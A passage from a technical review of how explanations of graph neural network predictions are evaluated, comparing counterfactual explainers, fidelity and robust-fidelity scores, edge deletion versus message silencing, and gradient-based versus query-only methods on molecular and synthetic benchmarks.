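On BA-2Motifs, changing a single edge was always enough to flip the prediction, so the query-only baseline matched GCFExplainer's perfect validity with fewer edits than any other method. On BBBP, the baseline often ran out of time because a molecule of average size has about 10 million combinations of up to two edge removals and two edge additions. GCFExplainer flipped the prediction for every molecule, but it changed about 17 edges in molecules that have 25 on average. It also needed 75 minutes of training, while D4Explainer needed more than five hours.

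The edit counts favour methods with low validity, because they cover only the graphs whose predictions a method flipped. CF²'s average of 2.1 edits on BBBP comes from just 22% of the molecules, which were probably the easiest to flip.

About 40% of the baseline's edits on BA-2Motifs didn't touch the motif that defines the class. Villia and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor explanations. But each of those edits flipped the GNN's prediction, so the GNN may rely on more than the motif.

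For node classification, CF-GNNExplainer flipped every prediction on three of the four datasets by removing fewer than three edges on average. On the fourth, Tree-Cycles, it flipped only 39% of predictions, probably because removing edges can't turn part of a tree into a cycle. The study had no query-only baseline for nodes and did not test bidirectional search on either task.

### Impossible molecules

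An explainer that adds and removes edges freely can produce graphs that couldn't exist, such as a molecule in which a carbon atom has six bonds. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that XPlore may break the rules of chemistry, because it includes no knowledge of the subject. An auditor can still learn something about how the model behaves from an impossible molecule, but it is useless to a chemist who wants to make a safer compound.

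One remedy is to allow only valid edits. MACCS always returns a valid molecule and works with any model. When Prado-Romero and colleagues tested it on BBBP, it flipped only 40% of the predictions, using about 11 edits and 1,221 queries. MEG also makes only valid edits, but it needs the model's internal representation of each molecule.

Another option is to search a dataset for the closest real graph in the other class. The result is realistic, and the search always succeeds if the dataset contains both classes. But on BBBP the closest match was 28 edits away on average, which is too many to count as a small change to the original molecule.

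ATEX-CF, a gradient-based method, penalises implausible edits. The penalty grows when an edit changes a node's number of neighbours by a large proportion, or changes how many of those neighbours are connected to one another. This discourages unusual network structures, but it can't detect a forbidden chemical bond.

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces DR-CFGNN, which first runs SubgraphX to find the part of the graph that supports the prediction and removes a few edges there. It then uses a separate link predictor, trained on other graphs from the dataset, to suggest realistic edges to add. Users can label impossible bonds as negative examples during training, which makes the link predictor less likely to suggest them but doesn't rule them out.

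On BBBP, DR-CFGNN flipped 81% of the predictions with about three edits, a much better balance between flip rate and number of edits than any method in the table above. It took about 6 seconds per molecule, plus 55 seconds for SubgraphX. Its edits were also fairly stable. The sets it found before and after slight noise was added to the input had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.04 for RSGG-CE.

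Generative models try to learn what realistic graphs look like. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) partly scrambles a molecule, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild it with a desired property. The method was tested on drug-like molecules from the ZINC database, with a certain range of solubility in fat relative to water as the target. With little scrambling, 59% of the results were chemically valid, and 32% of those were in the target range. With heavy scrambling, only 16% were valid, and 50% of those were in range, so the share that met both conditions fell from about 19% to 8%. The target was a property that software can calculate from the molecule, not a GNN's prediction, so these figures don't show how well the method would explain a GNN.

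## What fidelity scores measure when parts of a graph are removed

In the either-part example, the explanation {A} has a Fid− of 0.05 and a Fid+ of 0.05, so it is nearly sufficient but looks unnecessary. Both scores describe the model correctly, because B can take A's place. Combining them into one number can mislead. The characterization score, which is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, is 0.095 for {A} in this example. It is higher, at 0.32, in the both-parts example, even though A has no effect by itself there and leaves the probability at 0.10.

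Papers also compute the two scores differently, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing results. Some use labels instead of probabilities, which gives {A} exactly 0 on both scores in the either-part example. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the probability of the true class, takes the absolute value of each change, and subtracts the average from 1 so that higher is better. If the probability rises by 0.3 on one graph and falls by 0.3 on another, the signed changes average 0 but the absolute changes average 0.3. The names vary too. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) describes Fid+ as "sufficiency", which most papers measure with Fid−.

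### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar graph?

Every version of fidelity runs the model on a graph with parts missing, and such graphs may differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. If the probability of a class falls, the missing parts may have been evidence for that class, or the model may just be responding erratically to an unfamiliar input.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MUTAG, the dataset of mutagenic molecules. The standard explanation for a mutagenic molecule is an NO₂ group, which has only two edges. To compute Fid−, the evaluator has to run this fragment through a GNN trained on whole molecules. Amara and colleagues found that a GIN trained on MUTAG placed the embeddings of fragments from toxic molecules closer to those of non-toxic molecules,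 and classified the fragments as non-toxic.

The score accurately reflects the GIN's output on the fragment, but an explanation should identify what the model relied on in the whole molecule. The fragment's output is good evidence of that only if the model treats the NO₂ group similarly in both.

Zheng and colleagues use a simple formula to model the problem. They assume that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

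$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph, and $\delta$ controls how quickly the classifier deteriorates. With $\delta=0.5$, the probability is 50% for a graph that differs by three edges and 20% for one that differs by 24. Removing most of a molecule is therefore much riskier than removing a bond or two.

Amara and colleagues tested how misleading ordinary fidelity can be by scoring three artificial explainers. Truth returns the ground-truth edges, Inverse returns all the others, and Random gives each edge a random score. On every dataset but Benzene, Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 when the GNN was given only the explanation. Random scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and Inverse scored highest by a wide margin on a dataset of handwritten digits. Distribution shift may explain these results, but explanation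 size may also have helped Inverse on the digits. The ground truth covers about 24% of the edges in those graphs, so Inverse keeps about three quarters of each graph, which makes it easier to preserve the prediction.

Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that used scores of this kind, and by their count 14 did not correct for distribution shift. One of the two exceptions is Zorro, the label-only explainer that replaces unselected features with random noise.

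### Robust fidelity: removing only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to make smaller changes. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random sample of a set of edges that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. If $G$ is the graph, $\Psi$ the explanation and $f_y$ the probability the model gives to class $y$, the robust scores are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G)-f_y(G-E_{\alpha_1}(\Psi))\big]$$

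$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G)-f_y(\Psi+E_{\alpha_2}(G-\Psi))\big]$$

The first score removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation's edges. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives the ordinary scores. Zheng and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9, so each score removes only about a tenth of the edges it tests. (They call $\alpha$ an "erasure probability", which is misleading, because in both formulas it is the chance that the sample includes an edge.)

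To test the scores, they removed some correct edges from ground-truth explanations and added some wrong ones. They then checked whether each score ranked the damaged explanations by their distance from the ground truth. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and that distance. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+, which should fall as the explanation gets worse, and 1 for Fid−, which should rise.

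| | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
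| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores are almost perfect in seven rows, while ordinary fidelity often has little relation to explanation quality. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, all four scores rank the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed for classifying graphs, generalises poorly to nodes on this dataset. The GIN may also rely on something other than the grid, in which case the ground truth is the wrong standard for judging the explanations.

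Zheng and colleagues held the share of added wrong edges fixed when calculating each correlation, then averaged the correlations. The results therefore show that the robust scores get worse when an explanation leaves out motif edges, but not whether they get worse when it includes unnecessary ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation consisting of the whole graph can still get the best possible scores.

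Small changes also make redundancy harder to see. Suppose the explanation is {A, B} and the robust score removes each part with probability 0.1:

| | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| Either-part example | 0.80 | 0.017 |
| Both-parts example | 0.80 | 0.152 |

The robust score distinguishes the two models, which ordinary Fid+ can't do. But it removes both parts only 1% of the time, so in the either-part example it makes the pair look almost irrelevant. Using both scores would be better than replacing one with the other.

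Computing robust fidelity requires only queries to the model. Zheng and colleagues took 50 samples, so computing both scores takes about 100 queries per explanation. An outsider can easily run that many if the model accepts graphs with edges removed.

### Training the model on reduced graphs

Amara and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, removes many edges but first gives the GNN a chance to get used to the damage. It explains every training and test graph, removes the top share $t$ of the edges in each explanation, and continues training the GNN on the reduced training graphs (fine-tuning). The score is the error rate on the reduced test graphs:

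$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{TestAcc}(t)$$

If the error rate rises even after fine-tuning, the removed edges contained information that the GNN couldn't recover from the rest of the graph. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,0.1,\dots,0.8}(1-t)\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

A 0.30 rise in the error rate adds 0.30 to EdgeRank if it occurs when the first tenth of the edges is removed, but only 0.06 if it occurs in the last step.

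On BA-HouseGrid, where a graph's class depends on whether it contains a house or a grid, removing Inverse's uninformative edges lowered the original GNN's accuracy. The same removals had no effect after fine-tuning, so the original drop probably occurred because the altered graphs were unlike those the GNN was trained on. This is the clearest evidence that distribution shift can distort fidelity.

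Removing random edges did more damage than removing the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer, RCExplainer or Occlusion, which tests parts by removing them one at a time. Random removal does so much damage because losing just a few edges of a motif can be enough to destroy it. On every dataset except Benzene, Random did about as much damage as Truth. PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer did well on both scores.

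But the fine-tuned GNN is no longer the model the explainer explained. Suppose the original GNN relies only on A, although B would indicate the class equally well. If an explainer correctly reports A, GInX-Eval removes it, the GNN learns to use B, and the accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide each other's importance until the procedure has removed them all. GInX-Eval measures how much information the edges contain about the class, not which edges the original model used.

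The loss of accuracy also depends on how the procedure removes edges. When Amara and colleagues set the edges' weights to zero instead of deleting them from the graph, accuracy typically fell about a tenth as much. They conclude that the GNN can still learn from these edges.

Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for models that are available only through an interface, but it works only if the interface allows fine-tuning and the user has labelled training graphs. An auditor who can only submit graphs and read predictions could fine-tune a copy of the model instead, but the score would then apply to the copy.

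According to *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026), *F-Fidelity* (2025), largely by the group behind robust fidelity, also uses fine-tuning. F-Fidelity therefore needs more than queries too.

Another score is even further removed from the original model. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train new GNNs to focus on the nodes that an explainer selected. The score is the percentage improvement of these GNNs over an ordinary GNN on test graphs that differ systematically from the training graphs. An explainer scores well if it finds the real causes of the label, which is useful to a chemist. But if the original GNN relies on a misleading correlation, an explainer that correctly identifies that correlation will score badly.

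### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Robust fidelity limits how many edges to remove but does not define what "remove" means. An evaluator can delete an edge from the graph, so that the GNN recalculates everything that depends on it, or leave the edge in place and set the message it carries to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues showed that this choice can change the result.

Suppose a node has three neighbours, a, b and c, which send messages of 6, 6 and 3. The layer averages the messages, giving each a weight of 1/3, so the node receives 5. If the evaluator deletes the edges from a and b, the weight of c's message rises to 1 and the node receives 3. If the evaluator instead silences a and b by setting their messages to zero, the weight of c's message stays at 1/3 and the node receives 1. The two results differ only because c's message has a different weight in each case.

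Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and silencing give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the readout depends only on the final node vectors:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of an average, which divides by the number of messages.
- The weight of a message doesn't depend on which other edges exist.

GIN meets both conditions because it adds up the messages from a node's neighbours with equal, fixed weights. GCN fails the second because its weights depend on the nodes' degrees. GATv2, a graph attention network, also fails it because a node's attention weights must add up to 1 across its neighbours. The proof goes layer by layer. Both versions start from the same node features, and if the vectors entering a layer are the same, the two conditions ensure that the vectors leaving it are too.

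The choice between deletion and silencing also arises when an explainer removes edges to find out which ones matter, so Di Mauro and colleagues tested every combination of the two choices. They ranked edges with Integrated Gradients, which gradually raises a gate on every edge from 0 to 1 and adds up the gradient of the output along the way. They produced one ranking with the gates placed before the GNN calculates its weights, to imitate deletion, and another with the gates placed on the messages, to imitate silencing. They then scored each ranking under both kinds of removal by taking out the top 10% to 50% of the edges and measuring the area under the curve of the fall in the predicted class's logit.

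They trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and GNN type, with ten random seeds at each of four depths. The choice should make no difference for GIN, and the largest gap across its nine combinations was less than 0.00001. The table shows six of the eleven combinations that used GCN or GATv2 and had classifiers good enough to analyse. A positive number in either of the first two columns means the matching ranking did better.

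| | Deletion ranking's lead under deletion | Silencing ranking's lead under silencing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

A positive sum means that a ranking does relatively better when the test removes edges in the way the ranking assumed. The sum was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in nine of those each ranking also won under its own kind of removal. In the tenth, on Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking won both tests, but by much more under silencing. The exception was on BA-2Motifs, where the sum was 0.43 with two layers and −0.92 with four.

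The results also depend on how edges are treated and which output is measured. Each ordinary edge carries messages in both directions, and the main test treated the two directions separately. When they were treated as one edge, each ranking won under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations. Measuring probabilities instead of logits made the BA-2Motifs sum positive.

The results for GNNExplainer were less consistent. The PyTorch Geometric version silences messages. Its rankings got different scores under deletion and silencing in seven of the 11 combinations, but silencing gave the higher score in only five of those seven. The researchers also built a version that imitates deletion, but each version outscored the other under its own kind of removal in only four combinations. GNNExplainer often gave quite different rankings when restarted on the same graph, so these results are weak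 evidence about the method in general.

Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either kind of removal correct in itself. But an explainer that can only edit the graph can't silence a message, because that requires changing the computation inside the GNN. Setting a node's features to zero, as SubgraphX does, comes closer to silencing its messages, since it leaves all the degrees unchanged. However, the node's message is zero only in the first layer of a GCN, because in the next layer the node passes on what it received from its neighbours.

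For an auditor, deletion is often the right choice anyway. If she wants to know what a bank's model would have predicted without a certain payment, the answer includes how the model reweights the remaining payments. The limitation matters more when researchers compare explainers. A test that deletes edges may favour black-box explainers over ones that silence messages, and a test that silences messages may favour the ones that silence messages. This is an inference from the results for Integrated Gradients, since Di Mauro and colleagues did not test any black-box explainers in the crossed design.

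### Shrinking messages

Silencing has a side effect that Luo and colleagues, who introduced NICE, describe as scale drift. Many explainers multiply the message on edge $e$ by a number $\rho_e$ between 0 and 1. This takes away some of the message's information but also makes it smaller, so the next layer receives weaker inputs than it did in training. If $\mathcal S$ is the average squared length of a layer's messages, and edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total, then

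$$\frac{\mathcal S_{\text{masked}}}{\mathcal S}\le 1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

For example, if an explainer leaves the messages that make up 20% of the total squared length unchanged and halves the rest, the average squared length falls to 40% of its original value. This calculation is straightforward for a single layer, but in later layers masking has already changed the incoming vectors, and a message could even grow if the mask removed something that used to cancel it. But in Luo and colleagues' measurements, the messages shrank from the first layer on, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers of both GCNs and GINs.

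This also affects black-box explainers. In a GIN, deleting an edge is equivalent to silencing its message, so deletion also weakens the sums that the next layer receives. In a GCN, the remaining messages get larger weights, which offsets some of the loss.

Luo and colleagues' alternative, noise corruption, replaces part of each message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

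The random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the expected squared length stays the same. At $\rho=0$ the message contains only noise, and at $\rho=1$ it is unchanged.

They compared noise with masking on two tasks involving molecular rings. The table shows how much the prediction worsened when the GNN kept either the ground-truth edges or the same number of random ones.

| | Ground truth kept | Random edges kept |
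|---|---|---|
| Counting rings, masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Counting rings, noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring, masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Largest ring, noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues present the smaller losses under noise as an advantage. But a useful test should give a low score to an explanation that leaves out the evidence, and under noise the random edges preserved the prediction almost as well as the correct ones. Keeping the GNN's activity close to normal doesn't guarantee that the test will separate good explanations from bad ones.

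NICE uses noise to search for a small set of messages that must stay intact to preserve the prediction. On average across eight molecular tasks, it found more of the ground-truth edges than the best competing method. It needs gradients and has to change messages inside the GNN, so a black-box explainer can't use the same method. The closest alternative is to add noise to the node features, as Zorro does.

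### Measures that disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that all these scores average how far the model's output moves when either the explanation or the rest of the graph is changed. The scores differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the movement. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, the same explanation can be rated perfectly faithful under one set of allowed changes and completely unfaithful under another.

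In practice, the differences can be much smaller. On Motif, a synthetic dataset, switching between two sufficiency measures changed which of three GNNs appeared to have the most faithful explanations. But the leading models were only two or three points apart out of 100, which is within the variation between training runs.

Fid+ does not penalize an explanation for including useless edges. In both small examples, {A, B} and {A, B, C} have the same Fid+ of 0.80, although C has no effect. Robust Fid+ has the same weakness, because it removes each edge with the same probability however many useless edges the explanation contains. Zheng and colleagues' test couldn't detect it.

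Azzolin and colleagues solve this by removing a fixed number of edges from every explanation. In the both-parts example, removing one random part from {A, B} always lowers the probability by 0.80. Removing one from {A, B, C} lowers it by that much only two times out of three, so the score falls to 0.53. They base the number of edges on the average size of the graphs in the dataset, because if it depended on the individual graph, the same explanation could get different scores in a small graph and a large one.

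In a test of explanations containing the top 30% or the top 90% of a graph's edges, robust Fid+ rose slightly for the larger explanations, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34. Computing the new score requires only queries to the model, so an outsider can use it alongside ordinary and robust fidelity.

Azzolin and colleagues also question whether perfect faithfulness is worth pursuing. If a GNN is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs, any change within its reach alters the output at least slightly. A perfectly sufficient explanation therefore has to include everything the GNN can reach, which tells the user nothing. A useful explanation of such a model has to leave out small effects, so someone has to choose a threshold for which effects to ignore.

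### Explanations that score well without explaining

Some GNNs produce their own explanations. One part of the model, the extractor, selects a subgraph, and a second part, the classifier, uses it to classify the graph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that the subgraph can be worthless as an explanation even though the classifier receives nothing else.

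In their example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both unrelated to the class. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then predicts the class from the selected node's colour. The model is always right, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several published designs can reach the best possible performance while giving explanations of this kind.

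Such an explanation can get a perfect Fid− score of 0. For example, suppose a graph has more red nodes than blue, and the model selects the green node. If only the green node remains, there are no red or blue nodes, so blue still doesn't outnumber red and the extractor selects green again. The prediction stays the same, so Fid− is 0.

Azzolin and colleagues trained models to produce meaningless explanations on purpose. On MUTAG, a design called GSAT lost only one percentage point of accuracy, and its explanations almost always matched the ones the researchers had planted. They then checked how often different measures rejected the planted explanations. These are the percentages for GSAT:

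| | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| Sentences | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

The researchers' new measure, EST, tests an explanation against every type of change to the rest of the graph that the other sufficiency measures use. It is the most reliable overall, but it still misses about half of the meaningless explanations in the red-and-blue task. Comparing explanations with a ground truth is not reliable either. In another experiment, the researchers trained models whose explanations closely matched what people expected but left out features the models also relied on.

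These planted explanations come from the models themselves, but an auditor could face the same problem if a company supplies an explanation with each prediction. In the red-and-blue example, she could expose the misleading explanation with a few queries, leaving the green and violet nodes alone and recolouring red nodes blue one at a time. The prediction flips as soon as blue nodes outnumber red ones, although the node named in the original explanation hasn't changed.

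## How accuracy and cost compare with methods that look inside

One backward pass through a GNN estimates the effect of every edge and feature, while an explainer without gradients has to estimate them one query at a time. This could make it less accurate, slower or both, and published comparisons provide much more evidence about speed than about accuracy.

### The price in queries

The table compares the six black-box methods. It gives the number of queries each one needs, both as a formula and as a figure for a graph of 30 nodes in four communities.

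| Method | What it explains with | Output needed | Queries per explanation | One-off cost | Do repeated runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-Explainer | Nodes | Probabilities or label | $n+1$ = 401 | None | Not always, because the samples are random |
| GraphSVX | Nodes and features | Probabilities | $n$ = 1,000 | None | Mostly, because only about a tenth of the sample is random |
| SubgraphX | One connected subgraph | Probabilities | Up to $2TKDI$ = 1,200,000 | None | Not always, because the scores come from random samples |
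| DnX | Nodes | Probabilities | 0 | 1 query, plus training the copy | Yes for FastDnX, until someone retrains the copy |
| GECo | Communities | Probabilities | $k+1$ = 5 | None | Yes, if the software breaks ties the same way |
| Bidirectional counterfactual search | Edges to add or remove | Label | Up to $2B+1$ = 4,001 | None | Often not, because it edits in random order |

The figures are based on $n=400$ samples for PGM-Explainer, as in Vu and Thai's test on digit images, and $n=1{,}000$ coalitions for GraphSVX, including the full and empty graphs. SubgraphX runs $I=20$ iterations, each going from 30 nodes down to five in $D=25$ steps. It has $K=12$ possible removals per step and uses $T=100$ samples per score. GECo has $k=4$ communities. The counterfactual search stops after $B=2{,}000$ queries in either of its two phases, but it usually needs far fewer.

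The comparison also depends on the task. If the GNN classifies nodes, PGM-Explainer can use the same 401 queries to explain all 30 nodes, about 13 per node, while GraphSVX needs a new set for each node. DnX needs only one query for all the nodes, but 30 predictions would be very little data for training a copy, so using one query is mainly an advantage on large graphs. GECo explains only whole-graph predictions.

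Pereira and colleagues ran each explainer ten times on a GCN. Across those runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points for PGM-Explainer and 0.1 to 0.4 for DnX, depending on the dataset. They trained DnX's linear copy only once, so its figures exclude variation from training. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual explanations change, so these figures are only a partial measure of repeatability.

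### What a gradient adds

In some cases, gradients give the same scores as queries, only faster. Suppose a model accepts fractional parts, with $a$ and $b$ running from 0 (A or B removed) to 1 (kept). The simplest formulas that match the two small examples are

$$v_{\text{either}}=0.10+0.75a+0.75b-0.70ab,\qquad v_{\text{both}}=0.10+0.80ab$$

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the way from the empty graph to the full one. For part A, the scores are:

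| | Input×Gradient | Removing A alone | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-part example | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both-parts example | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Input×Gradient therefore almost misses A in the either-part example, just as removing one part at a time does. Integrated Gradients gives A the same score in both examples, as the Shapley value does. A real GNN may not follow these formulas between 0 and 1, so the scores can differ. But access to gradients isn't enough by itself to show how the parts combine.

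He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, found a similar link for GNNExplainer. Suppose a GNN has a single linear layer that adds up its neighbours' messages, and three neighbours contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to the logit of the predicted class. The gradients for the three edges are also 3, −1 and 0.5, and deleting an edge lowers the logit by that edge's gradient. GNNExplainer looks for the mask that makes the prediction as probable as possible, so without its penalty terms it keeps the first and third edges and drops the second. The resulting mask, 1, 0, 1, shows the sign of each gradient but not its size.

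With more layers, the result also requires that an edge's gradient keep the same sign however far the mask dims that edge. The best mask value is then 1 if the gradient is positive and 0 if it is negative. To test this, He and Mishne compared GNNExplainer with a rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. The two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 in a one-layer model that checks whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, and 0.85 in a four-layer model that predicts the distance to the nearest infected node.

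On real data, the condition held for most edges when the GNN classified nodes, but when it classified whole graphs, almost every edge's gradient changed sign at some mask value. Even then, He and Mishne found that GNNExplainer's masks resembled the simple rule, possibly because its penalties push the mask towards few edges and values near 0 or 1. Their proofs mostly cover linear GNNs with two classes and treat each edge separately, so they may miss how edges depend on each other.

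One of their results does show an advantage of looking inside. In a linear GNN with several layers, the gradient can measure what an edge contributes in a single layer, whereas deleting the edge from outside the model removes it from every layer at once.

### The 2026 evaluation

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on ten tasks, using five datasets for predictions about both nodes and edges. Three of the datasets involve classification and two involve regression, in which the model predicts a number. The researchers trained two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks and generated about two million explanations. Besides time, they measured three things:

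- Stability: how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs again on the same input.
- Effective compactness: how many edges one must remove, starting with the highest-scoring, before the prediction changes. The count stops at 100.
- Pertinence: how often removing edges in the explainer's order lowers the output further than removing the same number in random order.

They replaced feature values with those of a typical example from another class. The table shows the node classification results and the range of times across all four kinds of task.

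| | Pertinence: features | Pertinence: edges | Changes needed: features | Changes needed: edges | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 | 0.3–1.3 |
| Guided BP | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 | 0.01–0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 0.9–2.7 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 3.4–12.4 |

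Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients had the best pertinence for features in all four kinds of task, and were at or near the top for edges. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because Integrated Gradients takes about 100 times as long for little gain. They write that methods with a single backward pass typically take less than 0.01 seconds, although the averages in their table are slightly higher.

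They attribute the gradient methods' lead to using the model's weights, and argue that GNNExplainer and GraphMask can't access the internals and must rely on random perturbations. This is wrong, because both learn their masks by gradient descent through the GNN. GNNExplainer's weak score on edges fits He and Mishne's finding better, since a mask that ignores the size of the gradients can't rank the edges well.

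The study included no strict black-box explainer. Nerini and colleagues required every method to handle nodes and edges, support classification and regression, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These criteria ruled out SubgraphX and GraphLIME, and none of the other black-box methods was among the eight included. The results therefore can't show how much accuracy an explainer loses by not looking inside the model.

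Someone without access to the model's internals could still use the same measures, because they only require querying the model. Effective compactness takes at most 100 queries per explanation. Pertinence repeats the removals in 35 to 40 random orders on average, so it takes up to about 4,000 queries.

Pertinence is hard to interpret on small graphs, however. In the either-part example, removing A and then B changes the prediction as quickly as possible, but scores only 0.50 because many random orders also start with A or B, and ties count as failures. In the both-parts example, the same perfect ranking scores 0.33. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties lower the score, yet they recommend rejecting explanations below 0.5, though they also advise users to take the task into account.

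### Molecules with known rules

B-XAIC, the molecule benchmark of Proszewska and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison because it includes several query-only methods. Its molecules come from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and average about 35 atoms. Besides the tasks on boron, rings and screening patterns, it has three tasks that involve detecting phosphorus, a halogen or an indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-atom ring containing nitrogen).

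The table gives results for a GIN. The "pattern absent" column again shows how often no atom's score stands out, and the other columns are ROC-AUCs.

| | Access | Pattern absent | Pattern present, all tasks | Screening patterns | Large rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided BP | Gradients | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Saliency | Gradients | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Input×Gradient | Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
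| Deconvolution | Gradients | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Shapley value sampling | Queries | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| PGM-Explainer | Queries | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SubgraphX | Queries | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Gradient methods are generally better than query-only methods at finding a pattern that is present. Shapley value sampling matches Input×Gradient over all tasks, but query-only methods fall behind most gradient methods on the screening patterns and large rings, where several atoms matter together. PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX do far better when the pattern is absent. This gives PGM-Explainer the highest combined score for all six GNN designs in the benchmark.

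The scores for absent patterns may make SubgraphX look better than it is. The benchmark counts an atom's score as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile or above the upper one. If an explainer gives 40% of the atoms a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the quartiles are 0 and 1, so only scores below −1.5 or above 2.5 would count as outliers. The explanation passes even though it highlights 40% of the atoms in a molecule where none should stand out. Proszewska and colleagues describe the test as a minimum requirement, not a full measure of quality.

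More queries might not close the gap on the harder tasks. For some small molecules, the researchers ran the GIN on every combination of atoms to calculate exact Shapley values. The average ROC-AUC was 1.00 for the three single-atom tasks and 0.98 for indoles, but only 0.77 for the screening patterns and 0.76 for large rings. On one molecule it was 0.10, so the Shapley values ranked the pattern's atoms almost last. Exact values have no sampling error, so either the GIN relies on other atoms too, or a single score per atom can't describe how it uses the pattern.

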